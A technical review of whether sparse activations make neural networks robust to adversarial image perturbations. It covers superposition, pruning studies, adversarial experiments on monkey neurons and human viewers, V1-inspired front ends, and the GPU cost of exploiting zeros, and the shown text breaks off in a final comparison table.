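With the weights fixed, units that stay inactive add nothing to a ReLU layer's sensitivity, as the local bound for such layers showed. Sparse activations also don't require concentrated weights. If the even matrix has the rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), an input equal to any one of these rows activates only the unit with those weights.

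The danger arises during training, because a penalty on activations also changes the weights. If training satisfies the penalty by making most units permanently inactive, the few remaining units must carry the whole signal, and the layer comes to resemble the one-row matrix. Even if no units become permanently inactive, a network that sends the same signal through fewer active units may need larger weights on each of them. Researchers can check for both problems by recording how often each unit responds and how the weight is distributed across rows. The concentration argument largely doesn't apply to a network that passes these checks.

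In the same paper, an L1 penalty on individual weights compensated for the harm from concentrated rows under L∞ attacks, but not for the harm from concentrated singular values under L2 attacks. The bound predicts this difference because only its L∞ version includes the number of inputs each row relies on.

### Features that share dimensions

Interference is a different problem, and it can occur even when the weights are evenly spread. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that it may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They use "feature" to mean a direction in a layer's activations that represents some property of the input. A layer with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. If it stores more than n features, which is called superposition, some of them must overlap and interfere, meaning that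 activating one slightly activates others.

A network can tolerate interference between features on ordinary inputs if few features are present at once, because negative biases in its units suppress the small false activations. But an attacker can make small changes to many features at once, chosen so that their effects on one target add up.

Gorton and Lewis studied this in a toy model devised by Elhage and colleagues. The input is a list of 100 features, x. The network compresses it into 20 hidden values, h = Wx, then tries to recover the original as

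x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimises the squared error between x and x′. The researchers control how often each feature is zero. When every feature is always present, storing more than 20 features would cause constant interference, so the network doesn't use superposition. As features become rarer, they interfere less often, and the network stores more of them in the same space.

Overlap between features helps the attacker. Suppose the network stores all 100 features as directions of length 1, spread evenly over the 20 dimensions. The squared overlaps between any one feature and all 100, itself included, then add up to 100/20 = 5. Leaving aside the constants and the ReLU, an L2 attacker can shift one recovered feature by √5 (about 2.2) times as much as in a network without overlaps. An L∞ attacker can shift it by up to about 21 times as much, because the attacker can also change each of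 the 99 other features by the full budget.

The researchers trained 30 of these networks, varying the share of features present from 100% to 10%. They attacked each network with one gradient step and an L2 budget of a tenth of the average input length. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. In a repeat of the earlier experiment by Elhage and colleagues, which calculates the strongest attack on each output separately, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99.

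That correlation is not conclusive, because making features rarer changes both the network and the inputs used to test it. Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse, whether making networks more robust reduces superposition. They kept the same range of inputs and added adversarial training, and the networks stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair of networks they compared in detail, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one. However, the robust networks were often harder to attack than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as the amount.

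### The evidence from image networks

Nobody can count a real network's features directly, so the evidence from image networks is indirect. Gorton and Lewis used ResNet18 networks that other researchers trained on ImageNet with L2 attack budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. For each network, they trained sparse autoencoders to rebuild its activations from 8, 16 or 32 features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks, much as Elimadi found for a language model. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis for it. But robust networks may also discard more detail, which would make their activations vary in fewer directions and be easier to rebuild, however much the features overlap.

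They also counted the autoencoder features that each image activated, using 100,000 images for each condition. In the last stage of ResNet18, clean images activated 126 features on average and images attacked with PGD activated 351. A single gradient-sign step raised the count only to 128. PGD evidently changes which features are active, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. But the count may also rise because an autoencoder trained on clean images describes unfamiliar activations badly and needs more features for them.

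The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't manipulate superposition in a real network and measure the effect on robustness. Their image experiments show that adversarial training changes something related to superposition, but they don't show how much of a network's vulnerability superposition causes.

### Sparse features are not sparse activations

In the toy model, sparser features lead to more vulnerable networks, but this sparsity is a property of the data. The 20 hidden values have no ReLU and no penalty, so nearly all of them can be non-zero even when only a few of the 100 features are present. The result is therefore not direct evidence against sparse activations as a defence.

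A penalty on the hidden activations might have the opposite effect. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1. If the network spreads the feature equally over 20 units, each unit's activation is about 0.22 and the feature adds about 4.5 to an L1 penalty, compared with 1 if a single unit represents it. The penalty therefore favours giving each feature its own unit, and features with separate units don't overlap.

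With only 20 units, the network would then have to give up most of its features or let some of them share units. A much wider layer could fit them all and still activate only a few units for each input. Gorton and Lewis also expect that having fewer active features makes a network more robust by itself, because fewer ReLU units are active to pass on a disturbance. They think this makes their experiment underestimate the harm from superposition.

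It would be easy to separate the two effects in the toy model by holding the data fixed and adding an L1 penalty to the hidden values, but Gorton and Lewis didn't run that test. Until someone does, their results are a reason to avoid crowding many features into a narrow layer, but not to avoid sparse activations.

### Does a robust network need more units?

Gorton and Lewis conclude that if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, a robust network would have to give up the advantage superposition provides, which is that it lets a network behave like a much larger one. The reply in the 2021 exchange had also suggested that robust networks need to be more complex.

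A small example shows why robustness can require extra units. Suppose a classifier takes two numbers, x and y, as input. Class A contains the points (0, 0) and (4, 0), and class B contains the point (2, 0.5). One unit can classify these points correctly by assigning a point to B whenever y is above 0.25.

An attacker who can change each number by up to 0.5 can move the class A points to (0, 0.5) and (4, 0.5), which puts the class B point halfway between them. Any straight line with both A points on one side also has the B point on that side, so no single unit can separate the classes under this attack.

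Two ReLU units can, by adding up

ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(2 − x)

and choosing B if the sum is below 1. The sum is 2 for both class A points and 0 for the class B point. The attack can change it by no more than 0.5, so every label stays the same. The robust classifier needs twice as many units as the ordinary one, but for any given input at most one of them is active.

Capacity therefore depends on all the units a network can use, not just those that respond to a particular image. Pruning either unit would destroy the robust classifier, while a rule allowing only one active unit would leave it intact. Likewise, the capacity argument need not apply to a wide layer with few active units, although the example only shows that this is possible. A very strict limit would still restrict what the layer can express, and dead units reduce capacity just as pruning does.

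### How much capacity can adversarial training spare?

The best evidence on capacity comes from networks with pruned connections. In *Sparsity Winning Twice*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks with most of their weights missing. For comparison, they also trained smaller dense networks with the same number of weights as the sparse ones. The table gives each network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at 8/255, using the version that did best on held-out images during training. The full network scored 51.10%.

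| Network | 20% of weights | 10% of weights | 5% of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller dense network | 49.04% | 46.81% | 45.99% |
| Random connections removed | 49.32% | 47.09% | 45.64% |
| Connections revised during training | 51.62% | 50.97% | 49.62% |

Flying Bird, the method in the last row, starts with random connections. At regular intervals it removes the weakest ones and adds missing ones where the gradient is largest. Capacity matters, since smaller dense networks and networks with random connections both lost about five points with 5% of the weights. But a network whose connections could be swapped for any others in the full set kept most of its robustness. This supports the idea that the range of available connections matters as well as the number in use, though Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the same holds for active units.

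Chen and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on networks that kept 20% of their weights. At the best point in training, the dense network's accuracy under attack was 47.41% and that of three sparse versions was between 45.90% and 47.55%, so sparsity brought no clear gain. By the end of training, the dense network had fallen to 41.59% and the sparse ones to between 42.45% and 44.09%.

The decline comes from overfitting to the attacked training images. Sparse weights reduce this overfitting, but stopping the dense network's training early avoids most of it without extra computation. Under a strong attack, removing 80% of the weights did not protect the network or harm it much.

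### Claims that pruning helps

Studies with weaker attacks have reported larger benefits from pruning. *Domain-Aware Pruning* removed 80% of a ResNet-50's weights, choosing those whose gradients conflicted between picture styles. On PACS, a collection of pictures in several styles, PGD with a budget of 2/255 left the dense network with 35.5% accuracy and the pruned one with 69.3%. At 8/255, the figures were 5.7% and 12.4%, and for pictures in a style that was new to the networks the advantage disappeared.

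PGD ran for only ten steps at these budgets, and only five at the smallest. The networks had no adversarial training, and the study includes results from neither AutoAttack nor a gradient-free attack. The gain at small budgets could be real, but a stronger attack might remove much of it.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, had earlier pruned connections in stages from networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, retraining after each stage. Moderate pruning made the networks more resistant to attack, but resistance fell once too few connections remained. In linear classifiers, pruning helped against L∞ attacks but not against L2 attacks.

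They also tested two heavily compressed MNIST networks from an earlier study by Guo, Yao and Chen. The network with 98% of its weights removed was more accurate than the dense version after a single gradient-sign step (38.2% against 26.6%), but the average L2 change needed to fool it was smaller (1.11 against 1.39). The network with 99% removed did worse on both measures.

Guo and colleagues support their results with a theorem about removing connections at random. It gives an upper limit on how sharply the class scores can change near an image, and that limit falls on average as more connections are removed. This doesn't contradict the argument about dominant rows, because the two compare different things. Guo and colleagues keep the surviving weights at their original size, so the layer loses energy as it loses connections, and random removal thins all the rows alike. The concentration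 bound compares layers with equal energy and shows the effect of concentrating most of it in a few rows.

### When a penalty on activations goes too far

Guo and colleagues also tested sparse activations directly by adding an L1 penalty on the activations during training. They used two MNIST networks, a fully connected one with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units and a small convolutional one, LeNet-5. The table gives the share of inactive units in the last hidden layer. The final column gives the average change needed by DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest L2 change that alters the label.

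| Network | Inactive units | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after one gradient-sign step | Average L2 change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, no penalty | 45% | 98.20% | 28.6% | 1.32 |
| Fully connected, moderate penalty | 76% | 98.27% | 39.9% | 1.59 |
| Fully connected, strong penalty | 95% | 97.96% | 21.0% | 1.14 |
| LeNet-5, no penalty | 51% | 99.11% | 73.9% | 2.78 |
| LeNet-5, moderate penalty | 97.5% | 99.19% | 77.3% | 3.17 |
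| LeNet-5, strong penalty | 99.6% | 99.10% | 67.4% | 2.08 |

In both networks, a moderate penalty improved resistance to both attacks, but a strong one made the networks easier to fool than with no penalty. The level of sparsity that does harm differs widely between designs. The fully connected network was already worse off with 95% of its units inactive, while LeNet-5 resisted attacks best with 97.5% inactive.

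The results don't show why the strong penalty did harm. At 95% sparsity, only about five of the fully connected network's 100 units were active on average, so each may have needed large weights, as the concentration argument suggests. The penalty may also have left many units permanently inactive, reducing the network's capacity. Guo and colleagues don't report how often each unit responded, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

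Both attacks are weak by current standards, and the study used neither PGD nor AutoAttack on these networks. A stronger attack would probably lower all the figures and might change their order, so neither the gain nor the loss is certain. If the pattern holds, clean accuracy is a poor guide to how strong the penalty should be. LeNet-5 lost only 0.01 percentage points of clean accuracy under the strong penalty, so a designer who raised the penalty until clean accuracy fell noticeably would go well past the level that made the network hardest to attack.

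## Is biological vision robust because it is sparse?

In the 2021 exchange, the commenter claimed that a network with properly sparse weights and activations could resist adversarial images as well as biological vision does. This assumes that the visual cortex is sparse, that it resists adversarial images, and that sparsity is the reason. Researchers have good evidence that the cortex responds sparsely. But its neurons proved easier to attack than most people expected, and in networks that imitate the cortex, most of the protection depends on noise.

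### Sparse responses in the cortex

Visual signals enter the cortex through the primary visual cortex, or V1, where many neurons respond to edges at a particular place and angle. Two-photon calcium imaging makes active neurons glow, so researchers can see which ones respond to a picture. In *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used it to measure sparseness directly in awake monkeys looking at natural images, and found the responses "super-sparse". *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons* also reports sparse responses, in the V1 of anaesthetised mice. The glow follows a neuron's electrical activity only indirectly, so the method can miss weak responses and make the cortex look somewhat sparser than it is.

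Neurons vary in how selective they are. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes a continuum of sparseness among 453 neurons in macaque V1 and 394 in V4, a later visual area. An average can hide these differences. For example, if 95 neurons each respond to 1% of images and five each respond to 81%, an image activates on average only 5% of the 100 neurons.

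In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field gave a reason to expect sparse responses. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* explains that when they applied sparse coding to natural images, the learned patterns resembled the receptive fields of simple cells in V1, the arrangements of light and dark that excite those cells. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* (Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese, 2011) later reproduced the full variety of these shapes in a network of spiking units, using only information available at each connection.

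The match isn't exact. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* cites work by Ringach, who found important differences between macaque receptive fields and the patterns that a closely related method learns. The match is also not evidence of robustness, because sparse responses save energy, and a brain could have them for that reason alone.

### Attacking a monkey's neurons

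Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, tested robustness in the inferior temporal cortex, or IT. This is the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects, about six stages into the brain, and corresponds roughly to the layer just before a network's final classifier. They recorded from 21 sites in IT and measured each site's sensitivity as

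average over images of [ the largest |r(x) − r(x + δ)| within the budget ] / σ

where r is the site's response and σ is the standard deviation of its responses to different clean images. A sensitivity of 1 means that the attack changes the response by as much as responses normally vary between images. Dividing by σ puts neurons and artificial units on the same scale.

Nobody can compute the gradient of a living neuron, so the researchers attacked a model of the neurons:

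1. They took an adversarially trained ResNet50 and added 21 outputs, one to predict each site's response.
2. They ran PGD on each output to find the image change that should raise or lower that site's response the most.
3. They showed the monkey the clean and attacked images for 100 milliseconds each and counted the spikes.
4. They retrained the model on the results and repeated the process with new images, over six days in total.

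At the smallest budget, the measured effect grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the last as the model improved.

The L2 budgets ranged from 1 to 10, on images with colour values from 0 to 1. A budget of 1 is too small to turn a single pixel from black to white. At this budget, people comparing the clean and attacked images spotted the difference 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

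The units of an ordinary ResNet50 were about ten times as sensitive as the neurons, which fits the usual view that biological vision is more robust. But the units of two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons. The comparison favoured the neurons. The attack on the networks used their exact gradients and 100 random starts, while the attack on the neurons relied on an imperfect model, so a better attack could only make the neurons look more sensitive.

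At a budget of 4, sites responded on average as strongly to their least preferred kind of image as they normally did to their favourite. At a budget of 10, the preference reversed, and these images drove the sites to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their favourite categories.

The experiment was small, and a sensitive neuron doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong decision. An attack designed for one site might hardly affect the others, and the brain could correct the error by combining many neurons. Guo and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for why perception seems stable even though neurons are sensitive. The other is that perception is less stable than it seems. Either way, sparse responses in V1 don't stop a disturbance from reaching IT.

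### Can adversarial images fool people?

The optical illusions and oversights that the reply in the 2021 exchange cited against human vision are a different kind of failure from a network's errors on adversarial images. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that illusions generally don't resemble small changes to natural images, and that nobody finds them by optimising a network's loss. A person who misses a large object or a repeated word is also failing to react to a big change, which is the opposite of a network reacting strongly to a tiny one.

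Elsayed and colleagues made images that fooled ten networks at once and showed them to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 32 levels out of 255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet. People chose between two classes, such as cat and dog, and made more mistakes on attacked images than on clean ones. They also made more mistakes than on images with the same perturbation turned upside down, so a general loss of image quality doesn't explain the result. When the picture showed neither class, people chose the attacker's class more often than chance.

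People with unlimited time generally weren't fooled. The researchers suggest that feedback and sideways connections, which need time to act, may protect them. The human studies come closest to supporting the commenter here, because units in sparse coding networks also suppress each other through sideways connections. However, the extra time might help only against images made to fool networks that lack these connections.

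Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found an effect without a time limit and with much smaller changes. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed something else. With changes of 2 levels, people's choices followed the attack 52% of the time in one experiment, where chance was 50%. A network that hadn't been used to create the attack followed it 85.3% of the time. The human bias was statistically reliable, but people still named single attacked images correctly in most cases, even with changes of 16 levels.

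Such results depend on how researchers ask the question. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that people's agreement with networks on adversarial images fell almost to chance after controls for the choice of images and the answer options. The side-by-side comparisons avoid some of these problems, but they measure a slight preference, not what a person believes the picture shows.

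A different attack had a far larger effect. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used an adversarially trained ResNet50 to design image changes with an L2 budget of 30, then asked people to sort the images into nine animal categories. About 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes designed with an ordinary ResNet50 had almost no effect, so earlier studies may have overestimated human robustness by using ordinary networks to design their attacks. The effect was similar for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, which weakens the idea that a little more viewing time protects people.

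The table converts the L2 budgets into equal shifts of every colour value, to make them easier to compare.

| Study | Viewing time | Size of change, in levels out of 255 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 100 ms | 0.7 to 6.6 | Monkey neurons slightly more sensitive than robust networks |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | Unlimited | 2 to 16 | Small bias in choices |
| Gaziv and colleagues | 200 ms | 20 | About 90% of answers changed |
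| Elsayed and colleagues | 63 or 71 ms | 32 | More errors than on control images |

A budget of 30 is large enough to raise doubts about the correct label. Guo and colleagues cite a finding that, above about 20, an attacker can fool people by pasting another object into the picture. Some of the altered dog pictures may therefore have become pictures of cats. But blending in a photograph of the target animal had no effect within the same budget, so the changes found using the network were much more efficient.

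These findings make biological vision a lower standard than the commenter assumed. Adversarially trained networks already match it at the level of single units, so a sparse network would have to do better than that to be an advance. People are still more robust in their behaviour. Gaziv and colleagues found that people typically needed about twice as large a change as an adversarially trained network for the same disruption. That lead is uncertain, because nobody can attack a person with full knowledge of their brain, and a stronger attack could reduce it.

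### Noise, filters and sparsity in a model of V1

Recording from a brain can't show which of its properties protects it, but researchers can build some of those properties into a network and remove them one at a time. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) first found that, among 30 networks, those that better predicted the responses of macaque V1 neurons were also more accurate under weak attacks (r = 0.85). They then replaced the first block of a ResNet50 with a model of V1.

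Their front end, used in networks called VOneNets, has 512 fixed filters, each sensitive to stripes of a particular width and angle. Half imitate simple cells, which respond to stripes at an exact position, and half imitate complex cells, which tolerate small shifts. The front end then adds random noise whose variance equals each unit's activation, as in real neurons. An activation of 0.324, the model's average, gets noise with a typical size of √0.324, or 0.57, so the noise is often larger than the signal.

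The table shows accuracy on ImageNet. The figures for reduced versions combine the full network's accuracy with the losses or gains the researchers reported.

| Network | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 16.4% | 75.6% |
| With the full V1 front end | 51.1% | 71.7% |
| Front end without noise | 20.5% | 74.3% |
| Without complex cells | 46.6% | 72.5% |
| Without filters for fine stripes | 47.3% | 67.0% |
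| Without simple cells | 49.1% | 69.6% |
| Without filters for broad stripes | 49.5% | 71.8% |
| Filter settings spread evenly instead of matched to V1 | 51.5% | 71.2% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | 52.3% | 62.4% |

Removing the noise eliminated about 31 of the 35 points gained, while no other change removed more than five. But adding noise to an ordinary ResNet50 gave less than half of the full front end's improvement on attacks and image corruptions combined, so the filters make the noise more useful. Matching the filter settings to V1 made no clear difference under attack. It may matter more for ordinary corruptions, since *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) reports an 8.72% relative loss of corruption robustness when the settings were spread evenly.

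The attacks were weak, with L∞ budgets of at most 1/255, a quarter of the usual budget for ImageNet. Each attack step averaged the gradient over ten noisy runs, and accuracy fell to 0% as the researchers raised the budget, which suggests that the gradients were useful. The network also kept more than half of its gain when the researchers turned the noise off during both the attack and the classification, so misleading gradients can't explain most of the gain. Training with noise had evidently made the later layers more robust.

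A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper supported publication but remained sceptical, partly because there was no clear explanation of why the front end should help. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) offered one. In a noisy network, repeated views of one image produce a cloud of different responses. If an attack moves the cloud only slightly, the clean and attacked clouds overlap, and later layers can't reliably tell them apart.

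The overlap between clean and attacked responses depends on the total shift. Suppose the noise in each unit is independent, with standard deviation σ. An attack that shifts one unit by 0.1σ is almost undetectable, since even an ideal observer would confuse clean and attacked responses 48% of the time. If the attack shifts 400 units by 0.1σ each, the total shift is √400 × 0.1σ = 2σ, and the error falls to 16%. Noise therefore hides small disturbances, but an attacker can overcome it by shifting many units slightly.

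Dapello, Feather and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers to separate clean from attacked responses. The classifiers mostly failed for very small attacks and succeeded for larger ones. More noise hid larger attacks, but it also made responses to different classes overlap, which reduced clean accuracy. Adversarially trained networks kept the effect of a disturbance small from layer to layer, while it grew in the noisy networks.

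Neither study varied sparsity separately. The V1 front end also isn't strictly sparse. Its units have an average baseline activity of 0.073, and the noise at that level has a typical size of 0.27, so hardly any output is exactly zero.

Sparsity could still contribute indirectly. Bricken and colleagues found that training on noisy images can make a network's activations sparser, and noise in the front end might do the same to the layers behind it. Researchers could test this by counting the active units in those layers in networks trained with and without the noise. If the noise does make the layers sparser, they could train a noise-free network to the same sparsity and measure how much of the protection remains.

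## Is activation sparsity too expensive on present hardware?

The commenter in the 2021 exchange blamed hardware for the rarity of sparse activations, saying that GPUs run no faster on zeros and that sparsity penalties are expensive. The reply was that GPUs do exploit some sparsity. Both statements fail to separate several possible drawbacks. A designer may have to compute a penalty or threshold, may lose accuracy, and may miss the speedup that skipping zeros could bring. Only the missed speedup depends on the GPU, and it doesn't make the network slower, because a GPU that multiplies every zero still runs a sparse network about as fast as a dense one of the same size.

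### What each defence adds to the work

In a convolutional layer where each output depends on a 3 by 3 patch of 64 channels, computing one output takes 576 multiplications and about as many additions. An L1 penalty adds two operations per output, taking the absolute value and adding it to a running total, which is about 0.2% more arithmetic. The increase in running time can be larger if the program has to fetch all the activations from memory again, but it can avoid this by adding them up while it applies the ReLU. MeanSparse compares each activation with the two edges of its band, which also adds about 0.2%, but unlike the penalty, it does this every time the network runs.

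Xiao and colleagues say that k-WTA has no significant overhead, because the time needed to find the k largest of N values grows in proportion to N, as it does for ReLU. But two operations can grow at the same rate and still take very different amounts of time. ReLU treats each value separately, so thousands of processors can work independently. Top-k has to compare values from the whole layer, 65,536 of them in the earlier example. *Spark Transformer* (2025), which uses top-k to speed up language models, replaces the standard operation with a statistical approximation and compares how much each one slows training. One such approximation estimates the cut-off from the mean and standard deviation. If the activations follow a bell curve, the top 10% lie more than 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so no ranking is needed.

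Iterative sparse coding takes much more computation. Each iteration after the first has to rebuild the input from the atoms and then match the atoms against the residual. This requires two convolutions of about the same size as the original layer, so ten iterations take as much computation as 19 ordinary layers. The effect on the whole network depends on where the layer is. In the CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18, the first layer accounts for about 1.8 million of 555 million multiplications.

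| Defence | Extra work in training | Extra work in classifying |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | About 0.2% | None |
| MeanSparse | One pass through the data afterwards | About 0.2% |
| k-WTA | One selection per layer | One selection per layer |
| Sparse coding in the first layer, ten iterations | About 6% | About 6% |
| Sparse coding in every layer, ten iterations | About 19 times the work | About 19 times the work |
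| Random pruning, averaged over 100 runs | None | 100 times the work |

These figures are counts of arithmetic operations, not measured times, but the differences are large enough to show that a penalty on activations is practical. It takes far less computation than adversarial training, which researchers routinely use.

The loss of accuracy depends on the design rather than the hardware. k-WTA lowered clean accuracy by a few points, and MeanSparse barely lowered it. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) found that a mild L1 penalty caused essentially no drop in language models' task performance, but that performance declined somewhat once fewer than 0.5% of the units were active.

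### Why a GPU gains little from scattered zeros

A GPU computes a layer by multiplying a matrix of weights by a matrix of activations. *A Novel Compiler Transformation for Fast Sparse Matrix Multiplication in GPUs* (2025) explains that the GPU splits this job into tiles small enough for its fast memory. Each value it loads is then used in many multiplications. Multiplying by zero takes as long as multiplying by any other number, so the GPU saves time only if it can skip a whole tile or knows in advance which values to leave out. Tiles are rarely all zeros. If 90% of the activations are zero at random positions, the chance that a 16-by-16 tile contains only zeros is about two in a trillion.

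The alternative is to store only the non-zero values and their positions, but this adds overhead. The positions differ from image to image, so the program has to find the non-zero activations each time. Storing an index beside each value can double the space that the value takes up. Memory access also becomes slower. GPU threads run in groups of 32, and the hardware merges each group's memory requests into as few transactions as possible, but scattered addresses need more transactions than neighbouring ones. Some rows also contain more non-zero values than others, so some threads sit idle while the rest finish.

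In *Sparse GPU Kernels for Deep Learning*, Gale, Zaharia and colleagues (2020) wrote routines that reduce this overhead. On Nvidia's V100 GPU, their routine for a language-type network with sparse weights became faster than dense multiplication when 71% of the weights were zero. Nvidia's own library needed 14 times fewer non-zero weights, or about 98% zeros, to match dense multiplication's speed.

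We can estimate the time for a layer that is 90% zero from these break-even points. At 71% zeros, the routine did 29% of the multiplications in the same time as the dense method, so each multiplication took about 3.4 times as long. In the table, we assume that this ratio stays constant as the number of zeros grows.

| Method | Time per multiplication, relative to dense | Time for a layer with 90% zeros, relative to dense |
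|---|---|---|
| Dense, zeros included | 1 | 100% |
| Ideal skipping | 1 | 10% |
| Routine by Gale and colleagues | 3.4 | 34% |
| Chip-maker's library | 48 | 480% |

The specialised routine speeds up the layer about threefold, compared with an ideal of tenfold, while the standard library makes it almost five times slower. The gain for a whole network is smaller. If layers like this take up half of the running time, cutting their time to 34% makes the network about 1.5 times as fast.

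Even the threefold figure is probably too high. *SparseDNN* (2021) reports a similar break-even point, about 70% zeros, on ordinary processors (CPUs). By the same assumption, a layer with 95% zeros should run six times as fast, but it ran only about four times as fast. Both studies also concern weights, whose zeros stay in the same places for every input, so a program can plan around them once. Newer GPUs do most of their work in tensor cores, special units that multiply small dense matrices very quickly, which makes the dense method harder to beat. Cetin and colleagues note that official sparse routines often run slower than dense ones on modern GPUs.

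The commenter's claim that sparsity brings no speed advantage was therefore slightly too strong in 2021, at least for weights. Gale and colleagues had already sped up a transformer and MobileNet, a small image classifier, by 1.2 to 2.1 times without losing accuracy. The reply was right that special software could exploit zeros, but with the standard library, a speedup would have required far more zeros than most networks have.

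### Zeros in regular patterns

GPUs handle zeros much more efficiently when they come in blocks, because the GPU can then skip whole tiles. However, this leaves less freedom over which values to keep. According to Gale and colleagues, forcing the non-zero weights into blocks can make a network significantly less accurate than letting them fall anywhere.

One compromise is the 2:4 pattern, in which at most two values in each group of four consecutive values may be non-zero. Nvidia's tensor cores have supported it since the A100 generation, and Haziza, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity*, point out that it is the only sparse pattern these units can speed up. In theory it doubles the speed of a multiplication, but the researchers measured a speedup of 1.5 to 1.7 times on an H100, a more recent GPU.

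Haziza and colleagues applied the pattern to activations in language models that use squared ReLU, which squares positive totals and sets the rest to zero. Between 84% and 98% of these activations were zero after training, so the pattern removes few non-zero values. If 10% of the values are non-zero at random, only about one group in 270 contains more than two of them, and keeping the two largest discards about 1% of the non-zero values, the same share the researchers observed. *ELAS* (2026) applies the same rule and activation function to language models whose layers are built from smaller matrices.

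The pattern can use only half of the zeros in a group, however sparse the layer is. It also speeds up only the multiplications with sparse activations, and the first multiplication in each block has a dense input. The measured speedup for the whole feed-forward block, the part of a transformer that contains the wide hidden layer, was at most 1.3 times.

Training raised a further difficulty because the hardware can exploit zeros only along the dimension it sums over, and calculating the weight updates means summing over successive words instead of over units. A unit that is inactive 99% of the time may still respond to ten words in a row, and the pattern would discard half of those responses. The researchers therefore shuffled the words before each block and restored their order afterwards. Without the shuffle, training levelled off early at a clearly worse result. Neighbouring patches of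 a photograph also tend to resemble each other, so an image network would probably need something similar. The accuracy tests imitated the pattern in software, and the researchers were still working on routines to speed up a complete training run.

*To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues, 2026) uses more of the zeros by combining 2:4 weights with a stricter pattern for activations, called Venom. Venom discards most of the columns in each part of the matrix, then applies the 2:4 rule to the rest. To make the activations fit this pattern, a router assigns each word to groups of units, and the program places words with the same groups next to each other. Individual matrix multiplications ran about six times as fast.

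The reported speedups for complete training runs are 1.35 times for a model with a billion weights and 1.39 times for one with seven billion. Both are estimates based on timings of individual operations. The figure for the larger model is hard to reconcile with its training schedule of 10,000 sparse steps and 38,000 dense ones. Even if the sparse steps took no time, the run would be only 1.26 times as fast as 48,000 dense steps.

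Mixture-of-experts layers avoid most of these problems because the GPU multiplies the chosen expert's matrices as ordinary dense ones. This form of activation sparsity suits GPUs, but it is coarse, since the selection is among a few experts instead of thousands of units. It can also be combined with sparsity among the units inside each expert. In *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating*, Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026) set 88.6% of the activations inside the experts of an eight-expert model to zero, with a modest rise in prediction error.

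### Skipping individual units in language models

Recent work on language models shows how useful scattered zeros are when engineers design the software around them. Lomeli and colleagues take a trained model, replace its smooth activation function with one that outputs exact zeros, and continue training with an L1 penalty. The program raises the penalty when the share of zeros is below the target and lowers it when the share is above.

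In these models, the feed-forward block has three weight matrices of equal size. One of them, the gate, determines which units are active, so the GPU always has to compute it in full. For each inactive unit it can then skip the matching parts of the other two. If s is the share of zeros, the block does 3 − 2s units of work instead of 3, and the ideal speed-up is

3 / (3 − 2s)

With the original gate and 90% zeros, the theoretical speed-up is 2.5 times, and it can never exceed 3. In tests, the block ran 2.06 times as fast on a GPU, and the whole model ran 1.53 times as fast on a CPU. A redesigned gate with fewer weights raised the GPU speed-up to 3.31 times.

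These timings are for a model that generates text for one user, one word fragment at a time. The GPU then spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, and it can skip the weights of inactive units. When the model processes several inputs together, it has to fetch the weights of every unit that any of them uses. If each input leaves a random 90% of the units inactive, only 43% are inactive for every input in a batch of eight, and about 0.1% in a batch of 64.

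Cetin and colleagues, from Sakana AI and Nvidia, addressed the harder case of large batches. Their routine records the non-zero values of each tile while the tile is still in fast memory, which avoids a separate search for them. With an L1 penalty, over 99% of the values in their models' wide hidden layers were zero. The largest model, with two billion weights, processed text 20.5% faster, used 17% less energy per word fragment and trained 21.9% faster. The smallest, with half a billion weights, trained 1.5% slower.

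| Study | Zeros | What the researchers timed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haziza and colleagues | 2:4 pattern | Feed-forward block, batches | Up to 1.3 times |
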